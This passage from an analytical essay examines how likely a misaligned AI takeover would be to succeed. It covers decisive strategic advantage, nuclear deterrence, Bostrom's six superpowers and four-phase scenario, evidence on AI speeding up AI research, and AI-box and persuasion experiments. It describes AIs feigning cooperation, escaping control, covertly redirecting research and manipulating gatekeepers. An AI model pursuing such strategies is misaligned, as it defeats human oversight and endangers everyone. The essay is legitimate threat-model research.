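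Christiano objects that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least through a country or an alliance, because a small group with better technology still does research more slowly than everyone else combined. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Even that would give it the equivalent of $10 trillion a year, about an eighth of world output when he wrote. A 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries.

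Another participant answered that a project does not have to outproduce the world if it can overpower the armies that matter, or steal faster than others produce. Christiano's figure also depends on the starting budget, since a project that already spends $100 billion a year would reach the same $10 trillion with a 100-fold increase. Still, he is right that the leader has to overcome an enormous difference in size, and that the others can combine against it. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) paraphrases the usual argument that some projects will always be only slightly less powerful than the front-runner, and that coalitions will form to counterbalance it. The Industrial Revolution went roughly this way. It concentrated power in a few countries, but there were always several of them, and Kokotajlo grants that they kept each other in check.

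Christiano agrees with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability could produce a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world, but he thinks such a jump is unlikely. So they disagree much more about how suddenly AI will improve than about what a sudden improvement would lead to.

### From advantage to singleton

A lead can disappear, and a takeover is complete only once humans cannot take control back. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) calls the lasting arrangement a singleton, which he defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that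 stayed in the background and enforced a few basic rules.

A leader with a decisive strategic advantage becomes a singleton by using its superiority to stop others from catching up, especially in technologies that could threaten it. Bostrom thinks the singleton might then be permanently stable if surveillance became good enough. A participant in Grace's reading group objected that no life form has ever dominated the planet in this way, and that a second AI could survive unnoticed in some niche for thousands of years. But as another participant replied, a ruling AI would only have to keep other AIs from growing too powerful, not eliminate them all.

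A successful takeover does not require a singleton. Several AIs could push humans aside and go on competing with each other, leaving people just as powerless as under one ruler. *The polarity problem*, a draft on whether one AI or many would end up in control, ties the outcome to the same comparison of speeds as Bostrom's: the first power-seeking AI can shut the others out if it gains power quickly compared with the lag before the next one.

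Bostrom argues that a superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage would be more likely to use it than a human group would. One of his reasons is that people tend to avoid risk. For example, a state that controls a quarter of the world's resources might be able to gamble them on an even chance of controlling everything or nothing. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, it should take the bet, which yields half of everything on average. If the value it gets grows only with the square root of the amount, betting and staying put are both worth 0.5 (0.5 × √1 and √0.25), so it is indifferent. A more cautious state would refuse, and most governments are surely more cautious than that. They also have moral scruples, and officials who might leak the plan or refuse to carry it out.

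An AI might have none of these restraints, but that depends on its goals. One whose goals are easy to satisfy would have little reason to gamble. Boldness can also make takeover attempts more common but less likely to succeed, since an AI that acts on a 50% chance of success will fail half the time.

### The American nuclear monopoly

Bostrom's test case is the period when only the United States had nuclear weapons. It ran from the Trinity test on 16 July 1945, which Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* uses as its starting point, to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. Bostrom writes that the United States may have had a decisive military advantage in those years, or been in a position to get one. It could have built up its arsenal as fast as possible and then threatened to destroy the nuclear industry of any country that tried to develop a bomb. Bertrand Russell, the philosopher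 and long-time peace campaigner, and the mathematician John von Neumann both favoured a hard line of this kind. A gentler option was to offer to give up the monopoly to a strong international government. The United States did not use force to pursue either option, and the monopoly ended.

If this was a decisive advantage that its owner chose not to use, it is good evidence that a short lead in one technology can be enough to rule the world. It would also show how much the outcome depends on the character of whoever has the lead. In the forum post *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Christiano guesses that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons would be decisive and a two-year lead would not. He estimates that by 1950, with more than a hundred weapons in the stockpile, killing people with atomic bombs was about ten times cheaper than with conventional firebombing.

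Several people who replied to him doubt that the United States could have won in this way before 1949. They agree that its arsenal in 1948 was small, though one puts it at fewer than a hundred bombs and another at barely a dozen, most of them unusable for lack of maintenance. The bombs had to travel in slow aircraft, which the new jet fighters might have shot down. Much of the Soviet nuclear programme was at secret, scattered sites. An attack on Moscow could also have led the Soviet army to overrun Western Europe. A participant in Grace's group added that the Soviet Union had already survived losing a huge part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities might not have defeated it.

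These objections come from forum comments, so their details deserve some caution, but they seem strong enough to reject the idea that the monopoly itself was decisive. To dominate the world, the United States would have had to defeat the Soviet Union and indefinitely prevent every other country from building a bomb. A later period is a better candidate for a decisive advantage. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* places the closest historical parallel in the years from the late 1940s to the mid-1950s, when only the United States had both practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb by then, but the United States still led in usable weapons.

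Whether AI would face the same delay between invention and mass production is unclear. One commenter on Christiano's post rejects the analogy because software, unlike a bomb, costs almost nothing to copy. Another replies that AIs still have to move atoms for anything really bad to happen. An AI could copy itself a million times in the time it takes to enrich a little uranium, and if it can win through hacking or persuasion, it may not need to produce anything else. If its plan depends on a new weapon, however, having a design would put it roughly in the position of the United States in 1945, which had invented the bomb but could not yet mass-produce it.

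The monopoly also shows that a leader has to know how far ahead it is. According to one commenter, some American planners expected the Soviet Union to need ten to twenty years to build a bomb. Anyone who believed that estimate would have seen no hurry to use the lead, and it would have been gone long before they expected to act. A superintelligence might judge its lead better, but its rivals would try to hide their progress from it.

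### Defeating nuclear retaliation

Anyone trying to take over the world today would have to deal with several nuclear arsenals. Calls for the United States to race towards superintelligence assume that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024) argues that this would be true only under two conditions. First, the jump in military capability would have to be extremely fast, since rivals could otherwise keep up with their own projects or step in to stop the leader. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage any rival project that seems to be heading for dominance. Second, the superintelligence would have to undermine nuclear deterrence, because a country that can still credibly threaten to destroy its attacker's cities has not lost, however inferior its other forces.

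Hendrycks and colleagues suggest ways AI might meet this condition. New sensors could make the ocean "transparent" and reveal the position of nuclear submarines. AIs might locate every mobile missile launcher, or design a missile defence that could stop any missiles left after a first strike. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that the political scientist James Fearon disagrees, arguing that countermeasures could thwart such methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome these countermeasures. They also mention that AI might make nuclear weapons easier to protect in some ways.

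The defender has the advantage as long as stopping one warhead doesn't make the attacker more likely to stop the others. If a country can retaliate with 100 warheads and the attacker has a 99% chance of stopping each one, the chance of stopping them all is only 37%. With 1,000 warheads, it is practically zero. An attacker would do much better to target something all the warheads depend on, such as the communication links that carry the launch order.

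But Katzke and Futerman's retaliation condition is about states, and a misaligned AI may not have to meet it in the same way. Deterrence works on the United States because it would not accept the loss of a major city even to win a war. An AI might not care about cities. It would need only enough computers, electricity and machines to continue after the retaliation, which is much easier than preventing the retaliation altogether. The defenders would also have trouble choosing targets, because the AI's hardware might be in their own countries, or they might not know where it was. Deterrence could still work in the early stages, while the AI depends on power stations and chip factories that people run, because a large nuclear war would ruin it along with everyone else. The threat would no longer deter the AI once it had an industry that could survive without humans.

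### What humans would lose

People could lose a great deal to an AI even if it fell short of complete world domination, the most it could win. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2025) distinguishes three kinds of loss. In domination, AIs have illegitimate power over people and can make them do things they would not otherwise do. A basketball coach also has power over the players, but that power is legitimate because they consent to it and it is used for their good. In incapacitation, people lose the ability to build good lives for themselves, for instance because they can no longer get food and shelter or form social connections. In disenfranchisement, humanity as a species loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

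Bales mainly argues that AI could become very powerful without any of this happening. An AI can gain power *to* do things without humans losing power, just as a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and influential while the patients also gain. Power *over* others is different, because nobody can have it unless somebody else is subject to it. The standard argument that AIs will seek power is about power to do things, since that helps with almost any goal. So anyone who moves straight from "AI will gain power" to "humans will lose it" is using "power" in two senses.

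Better arguments for the connection need further assumptions. An AI might seek power over people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Bales argues that its abilities would then have to lie in a "Goldilocks zone", where it is strong enough to control people but not so strong that it gains little from their work and has little to fear from them. Force would also have to serve it better than trade, which often takes fewer resources and is safer, at least while humans can retaliate or ally themselves with other AIs.

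An AI could also harm people without trying to control them, by taking the resources they live on. Even an AI far above the Goldilocks zone could do this, but only if it had what Bales calls broadly-scoped goals, which cover long periods and large scales. An AI whose goal is to make as much money as possible, forever and without limits, might take everything, while one whose goal is to give good advice about one stock in the next minute needs few resources.

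The most radical losses require AIs with enormous power and nearly unlimited ambitions. Bales accepts that the case for human disempowerment is relatively strong if AIs turn out as Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine them, but he considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative and leaves the question open.

The success conditional sets aside part of this doubt, but anyone estimating it must still specify what the AI has to achieve. Bales describes a future in which humans keep most of the Earth's resources while AIs take the rest of the galaxy. This could happen if humans had weapons so destructive, and so certain to survive a first strike, that trying to take the Earth wasn't worth the risk to the AIs. Humans would then run their own affairs but have no say in the wider course of civilisation. If that counts as a successful takeover, the AI's task is much easier than if it has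 to control every human.

### Winning by definition

Defining superintelligence as whatever can defeat humanity makes the success conditional close to 1 without learning anything about AI. Few people do this openly, but some definitions come close. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher (2025) describe superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humanity "in all strategically relevant activities". Those activities presumably include winning wars and keeping power, and an AI much better at them than all of humanity would be very unlikely to lose. Sotala notes that superintelligence interests people who study takeover because, "by assumption", it has the cognitive abilities that a takeover requires.

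A definition of superintelligence can include the ability to defeat humanity, but this moves the uncertainty from whether a takeover attempt would succeed to whether anyone will build a superintelligence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone builds an AI that beats every human at almost every mental task, and that 40% of such AIs could also defeat humanity if they tried. If beating humans at these tasks is enough to make an AI superintelligent, the chance of getting a superintelligence is 50%, and the chance that its takeover attempt would succeed is 40%. If a superintelligence must also be able to defeat humanity, those chances become 20% and 100%. The product is 20% either way. Multiplying the 50% from the first definition by the 100% from the second is a mistake, and it makes the danger look two and a half times as great as it is.

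Fearon raises a related problem when he asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, we cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues think he is using this to discount the threat, and they reply that a danger can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They are right, but the difficulty of imagining a superintelligence does not make its victory more probable either.

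We can avoid this problem if we define superintelligence by how well an AI performs at kinds of thinking that researchers can test without staging a takeover, such as science, planning or programming. That definition leaves open whether the AI could also rule the world. Barnett and Scher treat this as an open question elsewhere in the same report, where one of the challenges they list for an American project to build superintelligence is turning a lead in AI capabilities into a decisive advantage over everyone else.

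## The six cognitive superpowers and how one leads to another

A lead in AI capabilities can become a decisive advantage only if it is in the right capabilities. In Chapter 6 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom identifies six kinds of task that would matter most to an AI trying to take over the world. He calls overwhelming ability at any of them a cognitive superpower.

| Superpower | Tasks it covers | Use in a takeover |
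|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI research and programming, and other ways of improving thought | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opponents who also plan |
| Social manipulation | Understanding people and persuading them | Recruiting supporters, talking its way out of human control, steering governments and organisations |
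| Hacking | Finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems | Stealing computing power and money, escaping control, seizing infrastructure |
| Technology research | Designing advanced technology, such as biotechnology or nanotechnology | Creating weapons, surveillance systems and space transport |
| Economic productivity | Intellectual work that people will pay for | Earning money to buy influence, services and hardware |

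According to *Superintelligence 8*, the guide to this chapter from Grace's reading group, an AI has a superpower only if its ability substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI can therefore lose a superpower if others catch up. The rest of civilisation includes other AIs, so an AI that finds software flaws faster than all human experts combined does not have the hacking superpower if the defenders run an AI that is just as good.

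For some of the six superpowers, the standard is higher than a takeover requires. To have the economic productivity superpower, an AI would have to out-produce the world economy, but a few billion dollars would already buy it a lot of hardware and help. For strategy and hacking, the standard is closer to what the AI needs, because its opponents would be trying to beat it at those tasks.

### How one superpower could produce the others

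Bostrom argues that an AI that started with only one of the six superpowers could use it to acquire the rest. The strongest case is intelligence amplification, because an AI that is better at AI research than everyone else can build the abilities it lacks. If it deals badly with people, for example, it can design a version of itself with better social skills. It can also make itself better at AI research, which makes the next improvement easier to find.

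How far this goes depends on whether the AI improves faster than the remaining problems get harder. Suppose an AI needs a year to double its ability at AI research. If each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, ten doublings take about four and a half years, and the tenth takes seven weeks. If each takes 25% longer than the one before, ten doublings take 33 years. Both AIs end up about a thousand times as capable at AI research as they began, but the rest of the world has decades to keep up with the second.

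The other five superpowers work less directly. Bostrom suggests that an AI with the strategizing superpower might arrange for human AI researchers to concentrate on improving it. A persuasive AI could talk researchers into upgrading it, a rich one could hire them, and one skilled at hacking could steal their work and the hardware to run it on. In each case, somebody still has to do the AI research. So an AI with one superpower usually needs intelligence amplification to gain the others, and if that step is slow, money and persuasion can speed it up only to a limited degree.

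The indirect paths also give people more opportunities to step in. One member of Grace's reading group worried about an AI that traded shares so well that it gathered trillions of dollars. Another replied that the world would close its electronic markets before letting one trader become that dominant, and would make buyers sign on paper at the trading floor. The reply may overestimate how quickly regulators would act, but the AI's wealth would be hard to hide and useful only while other people honoured it.

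### Bostrom's four phases

Bostrom combines the superpowers into a takeover scenario with four phases. In the pre-criticality phase, researchers build a "seed AI", a system that can help improve itself. It depends on its programmers at first but gradually does more of the work. The recursive self-improvement phase begins when the AI contributes more to its own improvement than the programmers do. Bostrom expects an intelligence explosion at this point, during which the AI may develop any superpowers it still lacks.

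In the next phase, covert preparation, the AI makes a robust long-term plan, pretends to be cooperative and, if necessary, escapes from human control. In the last phase, overt implementation, it no longer needs secrecy and carries out the plan. It might begin by killing all humans so that nobody can oppose it.

In Bostrom's order, the AI reaches its full capability before it does anything that people would have to stop. Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares' story, instead escapes and starts a pandemic before it becomes superintelligent. Bostrom's order is safer for the AI, but only if self-improvement is quick. If it takes years, developers can study and modify many versions. A misaligned version that wants to keep its goals would then have to hide them before it has the superpowers that are supposed to make the deception work.

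### The wise-singleton sustainability threshold

Bostrom also asks how much ability an agent would need if it had no opposition, and calls this level the "wise-singleton sustainability threshold". A set of capabilities exceeds the threshold if and only if a wise singleton that had them could go on to take over much of the accessible universe. "Wise" means that the singleton is patient and understands the risks to its own existence.

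Bostrom thinks the threshold is low. Humanity's present intelligence would be enough to meet it, and so would some skill sets that are strong in only a few narrow areas. A wise singleton can develop slowly because no rival will overtake it while it learns. Bostrom estimates that the matter and energy it could eventually reach by colonising space could support at least 10⁸⁵ computational operations, which he equates with 10⁵⁸ emulated human lives.

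The threshold also implies that an AI need not have every superpower when it attempts a takeover. If one or two are enough to remove its opponents, it can develop the rest afterwards, even over thousands of years. But it must be able to sustain itself. An AI that defeated humanity but couldn't keep its own power stations running would be below the threshold. A wise singleton has no opponents by definition, so a low threshold is not evidence that an AI could defeat the opponents it starts with.

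### How much AI speeds up AI research

The best public evidence on intelligence amplification comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing employees. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

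The public part of METR's case relies on a score that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025 this score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The benchmarks cover tasks with clear goals, and METR is unsure how closely they track broader ability.

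Doubling the pace of progress takes far more than twice as much research, and Cotra (2026) estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the Anthropic project.

She starts from the fact that a model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of its software. Suppose computing power grows at rate c and efficiency at rate s, so that together they grow at c + s. If c stays the same, doubling the total requires efficiency to grow at

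2(c + s) − c = 2s + c,

which is 2 + c/s times its old rate. If c is between half of s and all of it, efficiency has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra considers that range reasonable, but widens it to between 2 and 3 because METR's estimate is uncertain.

Improving software takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which the rate of improvement is proportional to √(labour × experiment compute). If the compute doesn't change, improving software 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour. She raises her estimate to about 10 times the labour because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

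If Cotra is right, AI already adds an extraordinary amount of research labour, but most of it doesn't translate into faster progress. On her assumptions, a hundredfold increase in labour would make software improve only ten times as fast and overall progress 5.5 to 7 times as fast, before allowing for easy discoveries running out. She nonetheless argues that the acceleration could compound very quickly, because each better model speeds up work on the next.

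Davidson (2026), who writes for the research group Forethought, breaks this feedback loop into three stages in *Updates from METR report*. More capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. Davidson now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed. He has changed his mind less about the second stage. METR's findings are evidence against the view that extra labour barely helps without extra computing power, but he still finds it plausible that a shortage of computing power will limit the speed-up to several times today's pace. He calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

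The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is more alarmed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he emphasises that METR observed no bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, and writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. However, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of several specific bottlenecks, so readers have to take the most important part of the evidence on trust.

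OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's AI agents complete the research tasks that its staff give them. In October 2026, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs, but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) cautions that the mix of tasks changed over the period, so some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing better tasks to delegate.

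A 46% success rate is very useful when a person can spot the failures and try again, but much less useful to an AI working alone. If an agent had to complete five such tasks in a row, and its results were independent, it would complete all five about 2% of the time.

These companies still seem to be in the first of Bostrom's phases, though AI's share of the work is rising fast. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. METR found that AI cannot yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers told METR of "signs of life".

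Anthropic and OpenAI both have AIs that speed up their research, so neither company's AI exceeds the rest of the world combined, as a superpower in Bostrom's sense would. People also still choose what the research is for. A misaligned AI that wanted to use the research for a takeover would have to redirect some of the work without its supervisors noticing.

### Economic productivity and its bottlenecks

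Software is a good place to look for the economic productivity superpower because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier and compared what the two did next.

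AI tools that complete lines of code raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The effect shrank at each later stage of production.

| What the developer produces | Output with all three kinds of AI tool, relative to output without them |
|---|---|
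| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. This number measures how easily one input can replace another, and 0.25 means that each is of little use without the other. If A is the AI's output, H is human effort and the two have equal weight, their combined product is

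(½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

Suppose A and H both start at 1. If A then grows without limit while H stays at 1, output at that stage rises only to 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. An infinite supply of code would raise that output by about 26%.

Customers may be another bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in the total use of apps in their first three months. Either the additional apps are poor or people need time to discover them, and the data can't show which. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use.

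These results describe people working with AI. An AI that could do every stage itself would not have to wait for human reviewers, though it would still need customers unless it stole the money. So the study gives a reason to doubt that great skill at one task quickly turns into proportional wealth, but much less reason to doubt that an AI could earn enough for a takeover, since earning that much would not require making the whole software industry more productive.

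### Does an AI need practice?

Even a very fast feedback loop in AI research would not necessarily give an AI the other superpowers. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AIs get good at what they can practise, and that AI companies lack the data to let them practise most things. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed expects an AI that improves itself in an isolated data centre to keep improving at tests without becoming equally good at the real tasks.

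Reed thinks programming is a misleading example because it is so unusual. The internet contains a vast amount of actual code, so a model that learns to predict it is learning programming itself. For most other activities, the internet contains only descriptions and advice. He compares learning from these to training AlphaZero, the chess program, on commentary about chess instead of games. There is no public record of every step in winning a war or negotiating with a militia, so a model has nothing comparable to learn from.

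One reply is that future AIs will be more sample-efficient, learning more from each example. Reed answers that this doesn't help if there are no examples. Another reply is that the AI could simulate the missing experience, but to build a useful simulation, it would already have to know what counts as success. Even in programming, Reed notes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one popular test. Simulating a market is harder still, because the simulator would need to know the preferences of millions of people, who reveal them only when they have something to choose between.

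Reed illustrates the problem with Twilight Imperium, a complicated board game that takes about twelve hours to play. He spends weeks planning for each game, and his plans fail almost as soon as it starts. He expects the plans of a "superintelligence" that has only ever improved itself in a data centre to fail in much the same way when it breaks out.

Recent tests give his argument some support. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report METR's evaluations of publicly available models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models continue to improve exponentially on some tasks but remain weaker at tasks requiring judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also scored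 philosophical arguments less well than people did. AI companies can train models intensively on programming and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but judgment is much harder to check this way.

This gap in current models may not last. OpenAI's researchers complain about their agents' research judgment. They sampled ideas from the work on one recent model, GPT-6 Astra, and credited them to humans. But they say an AI agent contributed some key insights to that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

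The strongest reply to Reed is that an AI could acquire a general ability to learn and pick up other skills when it needs them. Humans did something like this. Our minds evolved in small groups of hunter-gatherers and later learned to fly aircraft and run central banks. There is also always some relevant data. For example, a diplomat who has never met a particular militia leader still knows a lot about how people bargain.

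Reed answers that nobody can develop a good general learner without testing it on a wide variety of real problems, as evolution did. That seems too strong, since AI companies already have a large variety of problems in programming, mathematics, games and text. It is an open question whether learning ability developed on those problems carries over to war or politics. The human example also partly supports Reed. A general ability to learn reduces the practice a skill requires, but pilots and central bankers still need years of training.

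An AI could practice a skill faster than a person by running many copies and pooling what they learn. If a skill takes 10,000 hours of practice, 10,000 copies could in principle accumulate that much in an hour. This works only when results come back quickly. Ten thousand copies could each start a company on the same day, but they would all wait months or years to find out which companies did well. In a takeover attempt, a failed try may also expose the AI before it has learned enough to succeed.

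Reed thinks that superintelligence is possible and that AIs will get the experience they need as companies deploy them throughout the economy, so he objects mainly to the speed and secrecy of Bostrom's second phase. His objection applies least to AI research and hacking, where an AI can test its code inside the data centre. Strategy, persuasion and business require more contact with the world, but an AI can practise them through ordinary work. An AI that negotiates contracts for thousands of companies is learning how to bargain with people, and its customers would have no reason to find that suspicious.

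## Social manipulation: how far persuasion could carry a takeover

Bargaining is part of what Bostrom calls social manipulation, the ability to understand people and get them to do things. An AI would need this ability most at the start of a takeover attempt, before it has machines of its own, because it would need people to do every physical task, such as installing a server or mixing chemicals.

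Bostrom's term covers several activities that work in different ways. Persuasion, as Simon (2026) describes it in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, changes people's minds by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject. Deception avoids that inspection. A technician who believes an email came from her manager can help an AI without agreeing with its goals. Bribery works on people who may suspect something is wrong but want the money. Coordination gets many people to act together, or to do separate pieces of a job that none of them sees as a whole.

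Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares' story, uses most of these. The Spectator's *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence* describes Sable starting cults that happily serve it, funding organised crime, and building a weapons laboratory in a remote barn with money from a man it manipulates through gambling wins. Some people might knowingly help an AI take over without being manipulated.

Almost all the evidence is about persuasion, but a limit on persuasion would not necessarily limit the other ways an AI could get people to help it. For example, a laboratory could fill an AI's order because it was a paying customer, without the AI having to persuade anyone.

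### The claim that words alone would be enough

The strongest claim about AI persuasion is that a superintelligence could get nearly anyone to do nearly anything just by exchanging text with them. Yudkowsky wrote in 2002 that a mind both faster and better than a human one "can probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". If so, locking an AI inside a sealed computer would achieve little, because somebody has to read what it writes.

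People often reply that they could always say no, because they can't imagine any words that would change their mind. Yudkowsky answers that failing to think of a convincing argument shows only that you haven't found one. That is a good reply to someone who is certain they would resist, but it does not show that a convincing argument exists. For some people and some requests, there may be no message that would work, just as no strategy guarantees a win at tic-tac-toe. *Levels of superpersuasion*, a forum post that ranks possible degrees of persuasive power, also argues that great intelligence does not guarantee the ability to get any result it wants through a single text or audio channel.

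### The AI-box experiments

Yudkowsky tested the claim by playing the AI himself. In each game he met a volunteer, the "gatekeeper", in a private chat channel and tried to talk his way out of an imaginary box. They had to talk for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky had to pay the gatekeeper if he still refused to release him. He played Nathan Russell for $10 in March 2002 and David McFadzean for $20 that July, and both let him out.

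He then wrote down rules for future games. The person playing the AI may not offer real money or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the release words doesn't count. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but may resist in any way, including by refusing to be convinced. Neither player may reveal their conversation without the other's consent.

In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky describes three more games, which he played after people began offering him stakes in the thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the next two and stopped, because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. His full record is three wins in five games. Even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample of the public, that result would fit a true success rate from about 15% to 95%.

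For the early games, Yudkowsky accepted only opponents who favoured keeping a superhuman AI in a box and who said they couldn't imagine it persuading them. Their confidence makes his wins more impressive. But they also cared enough about the subject to spend two hours arguing, and may have been unusually willing to accept whatever conclusion an argument led to. The later opponents, by his account, were mostly curious. Large stakes also gave them a reason to refuse to release the AI that no argument inside the game could remove.

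Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret so that sceptics could not read the winning argument and decide that they would have resisted it. The secrecy also prevents anyone from checking whether that argument would work outside a game. A gatekeeper might, for instance, give in to make other people take the danger of AI more seriously, and a guard at a real laboratory would not have that motive. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

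Other players have had mixed results too. Tuxedage announced two wins as the AI in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*, but also lost two games to opponents chosen because they bid the most to play. A commenter on *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* suggests that gatekeepers decide beforehand to politely refuse every offer, which would make the two-hour game boring.

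The rules favour the AI by making the gatekeeper decide alone, without consulting friends. Yudkowsky suggested variants with a committee of gatekeepers but left them for others to run. Suppose an AI can persuade any one guard with probability 60%, independently of the others. If three guards must all agree to release it, it succeeds 22% of the time. If any one of them can release it alone, it succeeds 94% of the time. So a laboratory's procedures could matter as much as its staff's willpower. In other ways the rules favour the gatekeeper, since a real AI could offer real money, lie about who it was, or keep talking for months.

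### Measured against human experts

Since 2002, it has become possible to replace the human playing the AI with an actual AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The comparison group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

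The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held around 10,000 such conversations.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | Extra points for AI |
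|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

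The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made only about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell which partners were making things up. A dishonest AI could therefore invent facts without losing much persuasive power, at least in a short chat where nobody looks anything up.

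Speed has diminishing returns. Going from 12 claims to 37 added about 4 points, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims. If that continued, tripling the number again, to about 110, would add only about 4 more points, and few people could take in that many claims in a quarter of an hour. A superintelligence might find better arguments instead of more of them, but this experiment did not measure how much that would help.

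The AI's effect on opinion also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. They detected no remaining effect from the human persuaders, and no effect from either on a new donation.

### Getting people to listen

Participants in these experiments had agreed to sit and talk. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first spent eight weeks with a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second had an unmodified chatbot. The third had the unmodified chatbot, followed by a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

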